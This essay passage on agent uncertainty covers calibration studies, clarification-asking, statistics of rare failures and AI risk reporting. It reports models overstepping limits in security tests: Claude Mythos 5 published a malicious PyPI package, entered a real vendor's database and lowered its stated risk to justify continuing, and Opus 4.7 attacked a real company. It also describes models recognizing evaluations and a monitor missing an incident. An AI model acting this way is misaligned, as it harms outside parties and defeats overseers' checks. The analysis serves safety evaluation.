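| Comparison | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful run with any failed run | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Between tasks, using average confidence on each | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Successful and failed runs of the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
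| Runs of the same task at the same step (all steps) | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

The ranges cover four versions of the reward. All four improved the overall ranking, while a control agent that learned only to write its confidence in the right format did not clearly improve. The between-task score also rose with all four, but only one gain was statistically clear. The within-task score didn't improve. It fell slightly on tasks that allowed a direct comparison with the untrained agent, by amounts that could be due to chance.

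The change was clearest at the first step. Before training, the agent's stated confidence was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks in a small test that removed randomness from its word choice. After training, its confidence at that step had an overall AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, even though it had received no feedback from the environment. It had learned to recognize some tasks it was likely to fail, but its first-step confidence still couldn't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

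Training may be part of the explanation. When all six attempts at a task fail, there is no successful attempt to compare them with, so training lowers confidence for the whole task. Hathidara concludes that agents can learn to judge individual attempts only if training contrasts attempts at the same task.

The evidence that training did not improve within-task forecasting is fairly weak, because the comparison requires tasks that both the trained and untrained agents sometimes solve and sometimes fail. Each version had only 7 to 13 such tasks, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain.

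In a second environment, the text adventure games of TextWorld, within-task AUROC did rise, by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three when compared on the same tasks. But the trained agent's average over those three steps was still only about 0.51, and Hathidara could not establish whether the reward for accurate confidence caused the gain. A larger model improved slightly overall on ALFWorld, though that could be chance, and there were too few successes in a simulated shop to judge.

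Even the between-task skill could help a developer decide which tasks to give to a person. After training, the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence belonged to runs that succeeded 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 49% before training and 20% for all runs.

### Why tasks and runs only partly match ignorance and randomness

Differences between tasks seem to reflect ignorance, while differences between runs of the same task seem to reflect randomness. Whether an agent can do a task at all is a fixed fact that it could learn, so uncertainty about it is ignorance. At the first step of a task, the agent has the same information in successful and unsuccessful attempts. Only its first choice of words could distinguish them, so even an excellent forecaster might have a within-task AUROC close to 0.5.

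As a run continues, the outcomes of chance events become fixed. Suppose an agent opens the wrong configuration file in one run out of five. Nobody can say beforehand which runs those will be. Once the file is open, the agent could discover the mistake by checking the file's name, so any remaining uncertainty about whether it opened the right file is ignorance.

An experiment by Suvarna and colleagues shows that agents do miss such evidence. They gave models the records of 32 finished attempts by Qwen at each TBLite task and asked each model to pick a successful one. Choosing at random would succeed 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would succeed 85%. Qwen reached 54% and GLM 65%. Both models read the same records, so the records must contain information that Qwen failed to use. On one task from the harder benchmark, Qwen judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one had passed.

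Ambiguous instructions also make it harder to tell from repeated runs why an agent fails. Suppose a user asks for dates in "the usual format" and the agent guesses day-first in half its runs and month-first in the others. Its results vary as if by chance, but the agent could remove the variation by asking the user which format they mean. If it always made the same wrong guess, it would fail every time and seem unable to do the task.

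Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance also depends on the question being asked, as it did for the weld. An evaluator can treat next month's tasks as random draws, but the agent's uncertainty about its current task comes from not knowing whether it can do it.

### Two steps that depend on one coin

Calibrated forecasts for single steps can combine into a wrong forecast for the whole task. Lin and colleagues give an example in which the same fair coin decides both steps of a task. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two forecasts gives 25% for the whole task, which is wrong because the steps are not independent.

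If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds. The answer is 25% only if the steps are independent. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both probabilities at one half, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ. The correlation is 1 when both steps need heads and −1 when they need opposite results.

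Multiplying the two steps' chances of success gives the chance that both succeed if the second number is the chance of success given that the first step succeeded. When both steps depend on the same coin flip, that second number is 100% if both need heads and 0% if they need opposite results. An agent that knew how the steps were connected could therefore revise its forecast for the second step after completing the first.

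The example also depends on what counts as a successful step. Suppose a step counts as successful only if the whole task can still succeed afterwards. When the steps need opposite results, the first step never succeeds, so a 50% forecast for it is wrong. Lin and colleagues point out that this definition makes the steps combine correctly but is hard to use, because nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible.

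In 512 runs of 134 ALFWorld games with Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the separate steps underestimated how often the agent avoided mistakes. The researchers counted a step as a mistake if it moved the agent further from its goal, using a planning program to calculate the distance after each action. The agent got through its first 20 steps without a mistake 62% of the time, while multiplying the rates gave 49%. At 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%.

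In these runs, assuming independence made the agent look less reliable than it was. Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can make it look more reliable than it is, because slight overconfidence at each step accumulates. When Lin and colleagues chained four separate questions, calibration errors rose from 0.16–0.20 on single answers to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain.

### Overconfidence late in a run

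Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely they were to succeed overall. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions that required it to search for several facts, with a limit of six steps. At the first step, its average confidence was 17 percentage points below the success rate. At the sixth step, among the runs still going, it was 32 points above.

Runs that are still going after many steps usually fail. Of the runs that ended after three steps, 77% succeeded, but only two of the 15 that reached the limit did. The agent should have lost confidence simply because it had not finished. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it can do a task, and that when it can do a task, it finishes within 20 steps 80% of the time. If it is still working after step 20, the chance that it can do the task has fallen to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%.

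The same drift appeared with other models and longer tasks. On ALFWorld, where runs could last 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence went from 12 points too low over the first ten steps to 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B's went from 30 points too high to 83 points too high. Llama's confidence was also worse than chance for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.29, so a monitor would have done better by reversing it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the search questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but it was overconfident from the start and became more so.

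An average over the whole run can hide this problem, because early underconfidence cancels late overconfidence. Applying a single correction to Qwen2.5-32B's estimates at all steps reduced its overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late estimates remained almost as overconfident as before. A developer who plans to halt failing runs needs to check calibration separately at each stage.

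### Matching the response to the uncertainty

A forecast of failure is useful only if the agent can act on it. Lin and colleagues match responses to sources of uncertainty. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask what the user meant. If the agent lacks a fact, it should look the fact up or hand the task to someone who knows. If a tool is unreliable, the agent can repeat the query or consult another source, and if an early mistake has spread, it can go back and replan. An agent that has only one overall probability of failure can't tell which of these to do.

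When chance remains after these steps, the agent can limit the damage from a failure. In the migration script example, the agent gains 5 by running the script, loses 1,000 if corruption occurs, and loses 1 by running a sandbox test. Making a backup instead would also lose 1, but it would reduce the loss from corruption to 100.

| Choice | Case R | Case I |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the database alone | 0 | 0 |
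| Test, then run the script if the test passes | −6 | 3.95 |
| Make a backup, then run the script | 3 | 3 |

The backup makes the script worth running in case R, where testing is useless. It is also a good choice in case I, though testing is slightly better. The worse mistake is to treat case R as case I, because the test passes and the agent then runs the script without the backup. With these numbers, an agent should prefer the backup unless it is more than about 90% confident that it is in case I.

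If a failure is due to chance and does no harm, it makes sense to try again. But more attempts help only if someone can recognize a success. When Qwen chose from its own 32 attempts, it lost much of the benefit of having made them.

The size of the risk alone doesn't determine whether to intervene. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may be impossible to undo. The probability of a mistake might be the same in both. They recommend comparing the expected utility of intervening with that of continuing:

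advantage = E[utility | intervene] − E[utility | continue]

Both expectations are conditional on everything that has happened in the run so far. Interrupting an agent before it opens a file might gain almost nothing, but holding an email for approval could prevent a serious loss.

### Getting agents to ask

Matsnev tested whether agents ask for clarification more sensibly if they report uncertainty about the request separately from confidence in their next action. Before acting, the agent rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 (only one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing), and had to ask if the rating was 0.5 or higher. Two comparison methods also let the agent ask, but used a single confidence number. Only one of them kept earlier confidence estimates in the agent's memory.

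The experiment tested five models in modified versions of ALFWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop, with 100 tasks for each combination of model, method and environment. Half the tasks had important details removed, such as the color of a product or the place to put a mug. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request.

Matsnev scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests it asked about. These are the averages over the five models:

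| Method | F1, household tasks | F1, shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single confidence number | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Single number, kept in memory | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate rating of the request | 0.68 | 0.46 |

On the household tasks, the separate rating improved F1 by 73% over the simplest method and by 36% over the one with memory. But because half the requests were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have an F1 of about 0.67. The new method barely beat that on household tasks and fell well short of it on shopping tasks. Always asking would annoy users, though, and F1 doesn't directly measure that.

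The results also varied widely between models. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked questions about 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. On shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the incomplete requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 already did well on household tasks with a single number, but with the separate rating its F1 fell slightly and its success rate dropped from 54% to 23%. Raising the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 improved its F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but made most of the other models worse.

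Rating the request may also distract an agent from its work. Across all models and environments, including three environments without missing details, success rates averaged 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with the separate rating. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents spending their reasoning on whether the request was complete. The difference is small, and each agent attempted each task only once.

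The experiment supports separating ambiguity from other reasons for doubt. It doesn't test whether agents can separate ignorance from randomness, because an agent's confidence in its next action still reflects both missing knowledge and chance. The omissions were also artificial, and real users may leave out details in ways that are harder to notice.

### An agent that can change what is reducible

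Kirchhof and colleagues think that interaction undermines the distinction between randomness and ignorance, because a chatbot's uncertainty looks irreducible given the conversation so far but reducible if it can ask a follow-up question. They note that one could even call this reduction an illusion, since asking the question only replaces the conversation with a longer one that has less irreducible uncertainty.

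Whether an agent's uncertainty is reducible depends on its circumstances, which is a good reason not to attach a permanent label to its 1%. In case I, the uncertainty is reducible if the agent can message a database administrator who knows the date format. If the administrator is asleep and the agent has no permission to read the database, it isn't, even though the script and the database are the same.

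But the right action has changed too. The agent should ask the administrator if one is available, and otherwise make a backup or wait until morning. A label that changes with the available actions is therefore useful, as long as the agent uses it to choose among them. When the agent decides whether to ask, it needs to know whether the answer could change what it does next. That question has a definite answer at that moment, given the agent's beliefs and the downsides of asking. If the label changes after the agent stops asking, the agent has already made that decision.

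In case I, repeated runs fail or succeed together whether or not the administrator is awake, so the agent should track whether runs share a cause separately from whether it can learn more.

Agents can also sometimes remove a risk they can't predict. In case R, the script fails when another program writes to the same record at the wrong moment. The agent can't find out when that will happen by asking questions, but it might be able to lock the database so that other programs have to wait. Randomness is irreducible only in the sense that more information won't reduce it, so an agent that stops at "this is random" could overlook a simple way to prevent the harm.

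Under this objection, the distinction depends on the agent's options, but it can still be useful. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms help researchers convey roughly what a method is for and choose training data, provided that they define the terms. For conversations, they would rather study how agents can detect missing information, ask about it and explain what remains uncertain.

An agent still has to guess whether asking a question will help. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that users may not know the missing detail either, and may lose interest if the agent asks too much. They suggest that the agent explain which possibilities remain and what would settle them, and keep numerical probabilities for other software. For the migration script, the agent could write "1% risk, unless this database stores the month first, which I can't check", so that an administrator would know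 to check the date format.

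## How evaluators report the chance of rare failures

An evaluator deciding whether to release an agent to thousands of users usually starts by counting failures in test runs. If the harm is rare, the count is often zero, and the evaluator has to judge the risk from tests that produced no failures.

### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose an evaluator has the agent migrate 300 different databases, once each, and no run corrupts any records. If every run has the same unknown chance r of failing, independently of the others, the probability of this result is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for r gives

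r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%. At any failure rate above the limit, the chance of 300 clean runs would be less than 5%. Statisticians approximate the limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs.

The limit is a statement about how surprising the data would be, not a probability that the rate is below 1%. To get that probability, the evaluator needs a prior distribution. If every rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the tests, Bayes' theorem gives a belief distribution with density 301(1 − r)³⁰⁰. Its 95th percentile is also about 0.99%, and its mean is

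∫ r × 301(1 − r)³⁰⁰ dr = 1/302

So the mean risk for the next run is 1 in 302, or about 0.33%. This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of failure as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k failures in n runs.

For several future runs, the evaluator has to average over the unknown rate again. The chance that m further runs are all clean is 301/(301 + m), which differs from the answer for a known rate of 1 in 302:

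| Further runs | All clean, averaging over the unknown rate | All clean, if the rate is known to be 1 in 302 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 50% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 9% | 0.005% |

The expected number of failures is the same in both columns. But when the rate is unknown, it may be so low that even 3,000 runs could produce no failures, or it may be closer to 1%, which would produce about 30. A developer who treats 1 in 302 as an established rate will be too sure of seeing a few failures and will underestimate the chance of many.

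The mean also depends heavily on the prior. The uniform prior implies a 50% chance of failure on the first run, which few people would believe of an agent nearly ready for release. The Jeffreys prior, which gave the ranges for the diesel generators, puts the mean at 1 in 602 after the same tests. The 300 clean runs also barely help distinguish between lower failure rates, since they have a 74% chance of happening if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and a 97% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

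The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the evaluator used only 30 databases and ran the script ten times on copies of each. If compatibility is a fixed fact about each database, as in case I, the repeats add no information. The evaluator has done only 30 independent tests, so the upper limit is 9.5% rather than 1%.

### Assumptions that every test shares

All of these figures assume that the agent fails as often in use as in tests. They do not account for uncertainty about that assumption, which could be wrong in at least three ways.

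The tests may not resemble real use. Users might have older databases or give vaguer instructions than the evaluators did. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The evaluators may also be mistaken about their own set-up, such as what the agent can reach over the network or whether the monitoring works.

These doubts can easily outweigh the sampling error. Suppose that, after n clean runs, the evaluator gives a probability q to the possibility that the tests are misleading, and thinks the failure rate in use would then be s. With the uniform prior for the other possibility,

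mean risk = (1 − q)/(n + 2) + qs

If q is 5% and s is 10%, the mean risk after 300 clean runs is 0.81%, more than twice the original figure. After 30,000 clean runs it is still 0.50%, because the second term doesn't depend on n. Evaluators can reduce that term only by checking the assumption.

Clean runs are especially hard to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. A model that recognizes every test and always behaves well in one is certain to produce 300 clean runs, so seeing them can't make it less probable that the model is doing this. Clean runs mostly rule out models that misbehave during tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, lists among its limitations that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed an earlier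 Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results of the alignment assessment.

Mistakes about the set-up can last a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic revised one of its past chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse after finding a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

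### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's computer. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, to get its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a real security vendor's database.

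There was plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It described a long list of real web domains as an elaborate simulation, and it never systematically tested whether it was in one.

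The model's uncertainty about whether the target was real was ignorance that a few checks could have reduced. At one point in the transcript, Anthropic's researchers interrupted to ask how likely it was that the target was real, and Mythos 5 answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, without any new evidence about the target. In 56% of the cases in which the model had admitted some chance of real harm, it responded to the same challenge by insisting that everything was simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. A developer who relies on an agent's own risk estimate therefore has to consider whether the agent would revise the estimate to justify what it is already doing.

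One of the incidents suggests that more runs would not have exposed the mistake about internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same exercise four times and attacked the same real company every time. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one. Anthropic found these runs only in a later search of about 141,000 transcripts. If evaluators believe that a network is sealed, a successful attack looks to them like a model doing the exercise well, no matter how often it happens.

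That search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The first three incidents comprised six of the 141,000 runs in the search, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate averages over many kinds of exercise, most of which did not combine a false statement about the network with a route to real targets. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The risk depended mostly on a fixed feature of the exercise, so it was closer to case I than to case R. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far those figures apply to real systems, since the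 newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

Chance also affected whether an internal research model stopped an attack. The model broke into outside accounts, then realized that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, the model continued the attack on most attempts. Someone who had seen only the original run might have concluded that the model reliably stops once it realizes that a target is real.

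Anthropic learned more by changing the evidence, which all the original runs had in common, than by repeating the same conditions. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. Extra repeats would have added much less. Anthropic notes that in one of its comparisons, several answers drawn from the same point in a transcript were so highly correlated that collecting more would barely have improved the precision.

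The same false belief can also defeat a safeguard meant to be independent. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors would have caught the other incidents Anthropic studied in depth but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. Live monitors that block dangerous actions, by contrast, reliably caught the behavior when Anthropic tested them on it.

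Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. The exercise gives mixed signals about whether the environment is real and has no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic had never tested that combination before, and it expects that other gaps remain.

### Bands, intervals and ratings

A count of clean runs can't express doubts of this kind, so several groups have proposed fuller ways to report risk.

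*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the nuclear engineers' method but changes how assessors find failures. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with measurable failure rates, as a reactor does, and it may fail in ways that no diagram includes. Assessors therefore work from a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They break each scenario into steps and use reference scales to place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide. They use theoretical scenarios to decide what to test, and correct their estimates using the test results. A workbook then combines the estimates for all the assessed risks into a report card, alongside a record of the evidence and assumptions behind each one.

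That record would have helped most with the security exercises. An assessor who had to write down "the test network has no route to the internet" would at least have given someone a sentence to check. The bands are less informative about ignorance because the scale fixes their width. After 300 clean runs, the middle 90% of the belief distribution spans 0.017% to 0.99%, a factor of 58, so a band one order of magnitude wide can't cover it. Case R and case I fall in the same band. Bands also widen when assessors combine them. If two steps each have a probability somewhere between 1% and 10%, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, even if the steps are independent.

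*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should connect two activities they now mostly do separately: mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each step is. On this view, most published figures about AI risk measure what a model can do, and should be an input to a risk model rather than its result. Zero failures in 300 runs is also an input. The evaluator still has to work out how many people will run the agent, what they will run it on, and what happens after a failure.

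They expect ignorance to dominate these estimates because AI has a short history, outside researchers lack access to the models, and developers fit the models to data instead of designing their internal logic. Their recommended methods include structured interviews with experts whose calibration has been checked against known answers, and copulas, which are functions that describe how several uncertain quantities vary together. Copulas can account for safeguards that fail together, but only if somebody has noticed the common cause.

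*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the work of the risk scientist Terje Aven. An evaluator who might have reported a 40% chance of inaccurate output would instead report a range, such as 25% to 50%, and rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. The paper explains this range as meaning that the evaluator is at least as confident of an inaccurate output as of two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as confident as of heads in one toss. The rating describes the available knowledge, not the quality of the work, so an evaluator who does a careful assessment with poor data should still rate the knowledge as weak.

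Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in hiring software and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. Three quarters of the results had no estimate of variability.

For the migration agent, a report in this style might give a failure rate of 0.02% to 1% and rate the knowledge behind it as strong for databases like the 300 tested and weak for others, because all 300 stored dates in the same format. This is much more informative than "1 in 302". But someone deciding whether to use the agent on a database with a different date format also needs to know how much to raise the risk estimate, and "weak" could mean doubling it or multiplying it by a hundred.

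### How precise to be

The best argument against reporting a single number is that it changes easily with the evaluator's assumptions. The figure of 1 in 302 looks exact, but a different standard prior halves it, and a 5% doubt about the tests more than doubles it. A reader who sees only the number will probably assume it covers everything the evaluator was unsure about. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore use bands, since nobody has the records of past accidents that would justify a point estimate for a new kind of AI failure.

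Leaving out numbers also has drawbacks. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs between risks and benefits. Words can also hide disagreements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* states its main claims in words, for example that a severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from one is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Two readers could accept both claims and still disagree tenfold about the remaining risk, which is 0.2% if the words mean 1% and 80%, and 2% if they mean 5% and 60%. According to the commentary on the report, Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk went from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in this one, and the words don't show whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

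Words make it harder to see shared assumptions too. Much of the argument in Anthropic's report rests on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight without leaving evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is wrong, with the following made-up figures:

| | Claim is right (90%) | Claim is wrong (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hidden misalignment | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
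| Chance that safeguards fail to contain it | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Chance of both | 0.1% | 16% | 1.7% |

Multiplying the two averages, 2.9% and 17%, gives 0.5%, less than a third of the correct 1.7%. Drawing two valves' failure rates separately when both depend on the same unknown is the same error. Even rough numbers are useful, because writing them down makes the dependence visible and shows that most of the risk comes from the possibility that the first claim is wrong.

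How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on the decision. In the sandbox example, the agent should run the script untested only if the risk is below 0.5%. A range of 0.001% to 0.1% is precise enough for that decision, even though its ends differ by a factor of a hundred, but a range of 0.4% to 0.6% isn't, because it includes 0.5%.

### Low risk, weak assurance

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report show how a risk can seem low even when the evidence for that is poor. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But the reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was relatively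 light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples found only in the internal version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The two verdicts are compatible because of the reason behind the first. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or the safeguards around them. Write the risk as

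P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

If the second factor is 0.1%, an evaluator who can't tell whether the first is 1% or 50% still knows that the risk is at most 0.05%. If more capable models raise the second factor to 10%, the same ignorance about the first means the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. An evaluation that can't rule out misalignment may therefore be good enough for one model but inadequate for its successor, even if the evaluators know as much as before.

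Their doubt about Anthropic's methods also makes the report's conclusion weaker evidence. If the risk would have been reported as "low" whether or not it was, the report should hardly change a reader's mind.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much more access to non-public data, reached a similarly mixed conclusion. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion. Whether a plausible crossing should count as an actual one depends on how much certainty the threshold requires.

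### What a threshold rewards

Touzet and colleagues describe a possible system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits. They leave those limits to policymakers. A regulator would also have to choose which number to compare with the limit. The nuclear regulator mostly uses the mean, and there is a general case for doing so, but a limit also influences how developers test and what they report.

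Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 0.5%. With the uniform prior, the mean falls to the limit after 198 clean runs, and the 95th percentile does so after 597. Limiting the 95th percentile therefore seems to reward more testing, but in this simple case the regulator could get the same effect by making the limit on the mean three times as strict, which would require almost exactly the same number of runs.

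The two rules can give different results when a developer suspects a systematic flaw. If the agent has a 4% chance of corrupting every database and otherwise never fails, the mean is eight times the limit but the 95th percentile is zero, as in case I. A fractile rule would let the developer stop investigating once the probability of the flaw fell below 5%, however bad the flaw would be. It could also reward a developer for relabeling ignorance as randomness, as the weld study suggests.

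Under a limit on the mean, developers gain nothing by relabeling, and a 4% chance of disaster still counts. But the mean can depend on numbers that are hard to defend. In the calculation with misleading tests, most of the mean risk came from two guesses, q and s. With the same test results, a developer who sets q to zero passes easily, while one who honestly reports a 5% doubt fails. A fractile rule also puts candid developers at a disadvantage, because overconfident ones report narrower distributions. Under either rule, someone other than the developer needs to set or check q, the probability that the tests are misleading. A regulator could set a default value for q and lower it only for specific evidence, such as an outside check that the test network is sealed.

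The mean risk of a single run doesn't show whether users' failures would happen together. A regulator worried about a shared flaw therefore also needs a limit on the probability of a very large total loss.

Counting rules also affect how developers test. If the regulator asks only for 300 clean runs, a developer can comply most easily by repeating a few easy tasks, so the rule should count distinct tasks. A developer could also repeat the series until one has no failures. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of completing any one series of 300 without a failure, but about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 20 series. The upper limit of 1% is valid only if the developer reports every series.

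A regulator may not want to rely on a probability at all for the worst outcomes. Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines risk estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. Nobody can yet guarantee what a language model will do, because nobody can derive its behavior from its design. But some guarantees can apply to its surroundings. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An engineer can check a network connection without estimating how the model will behave.
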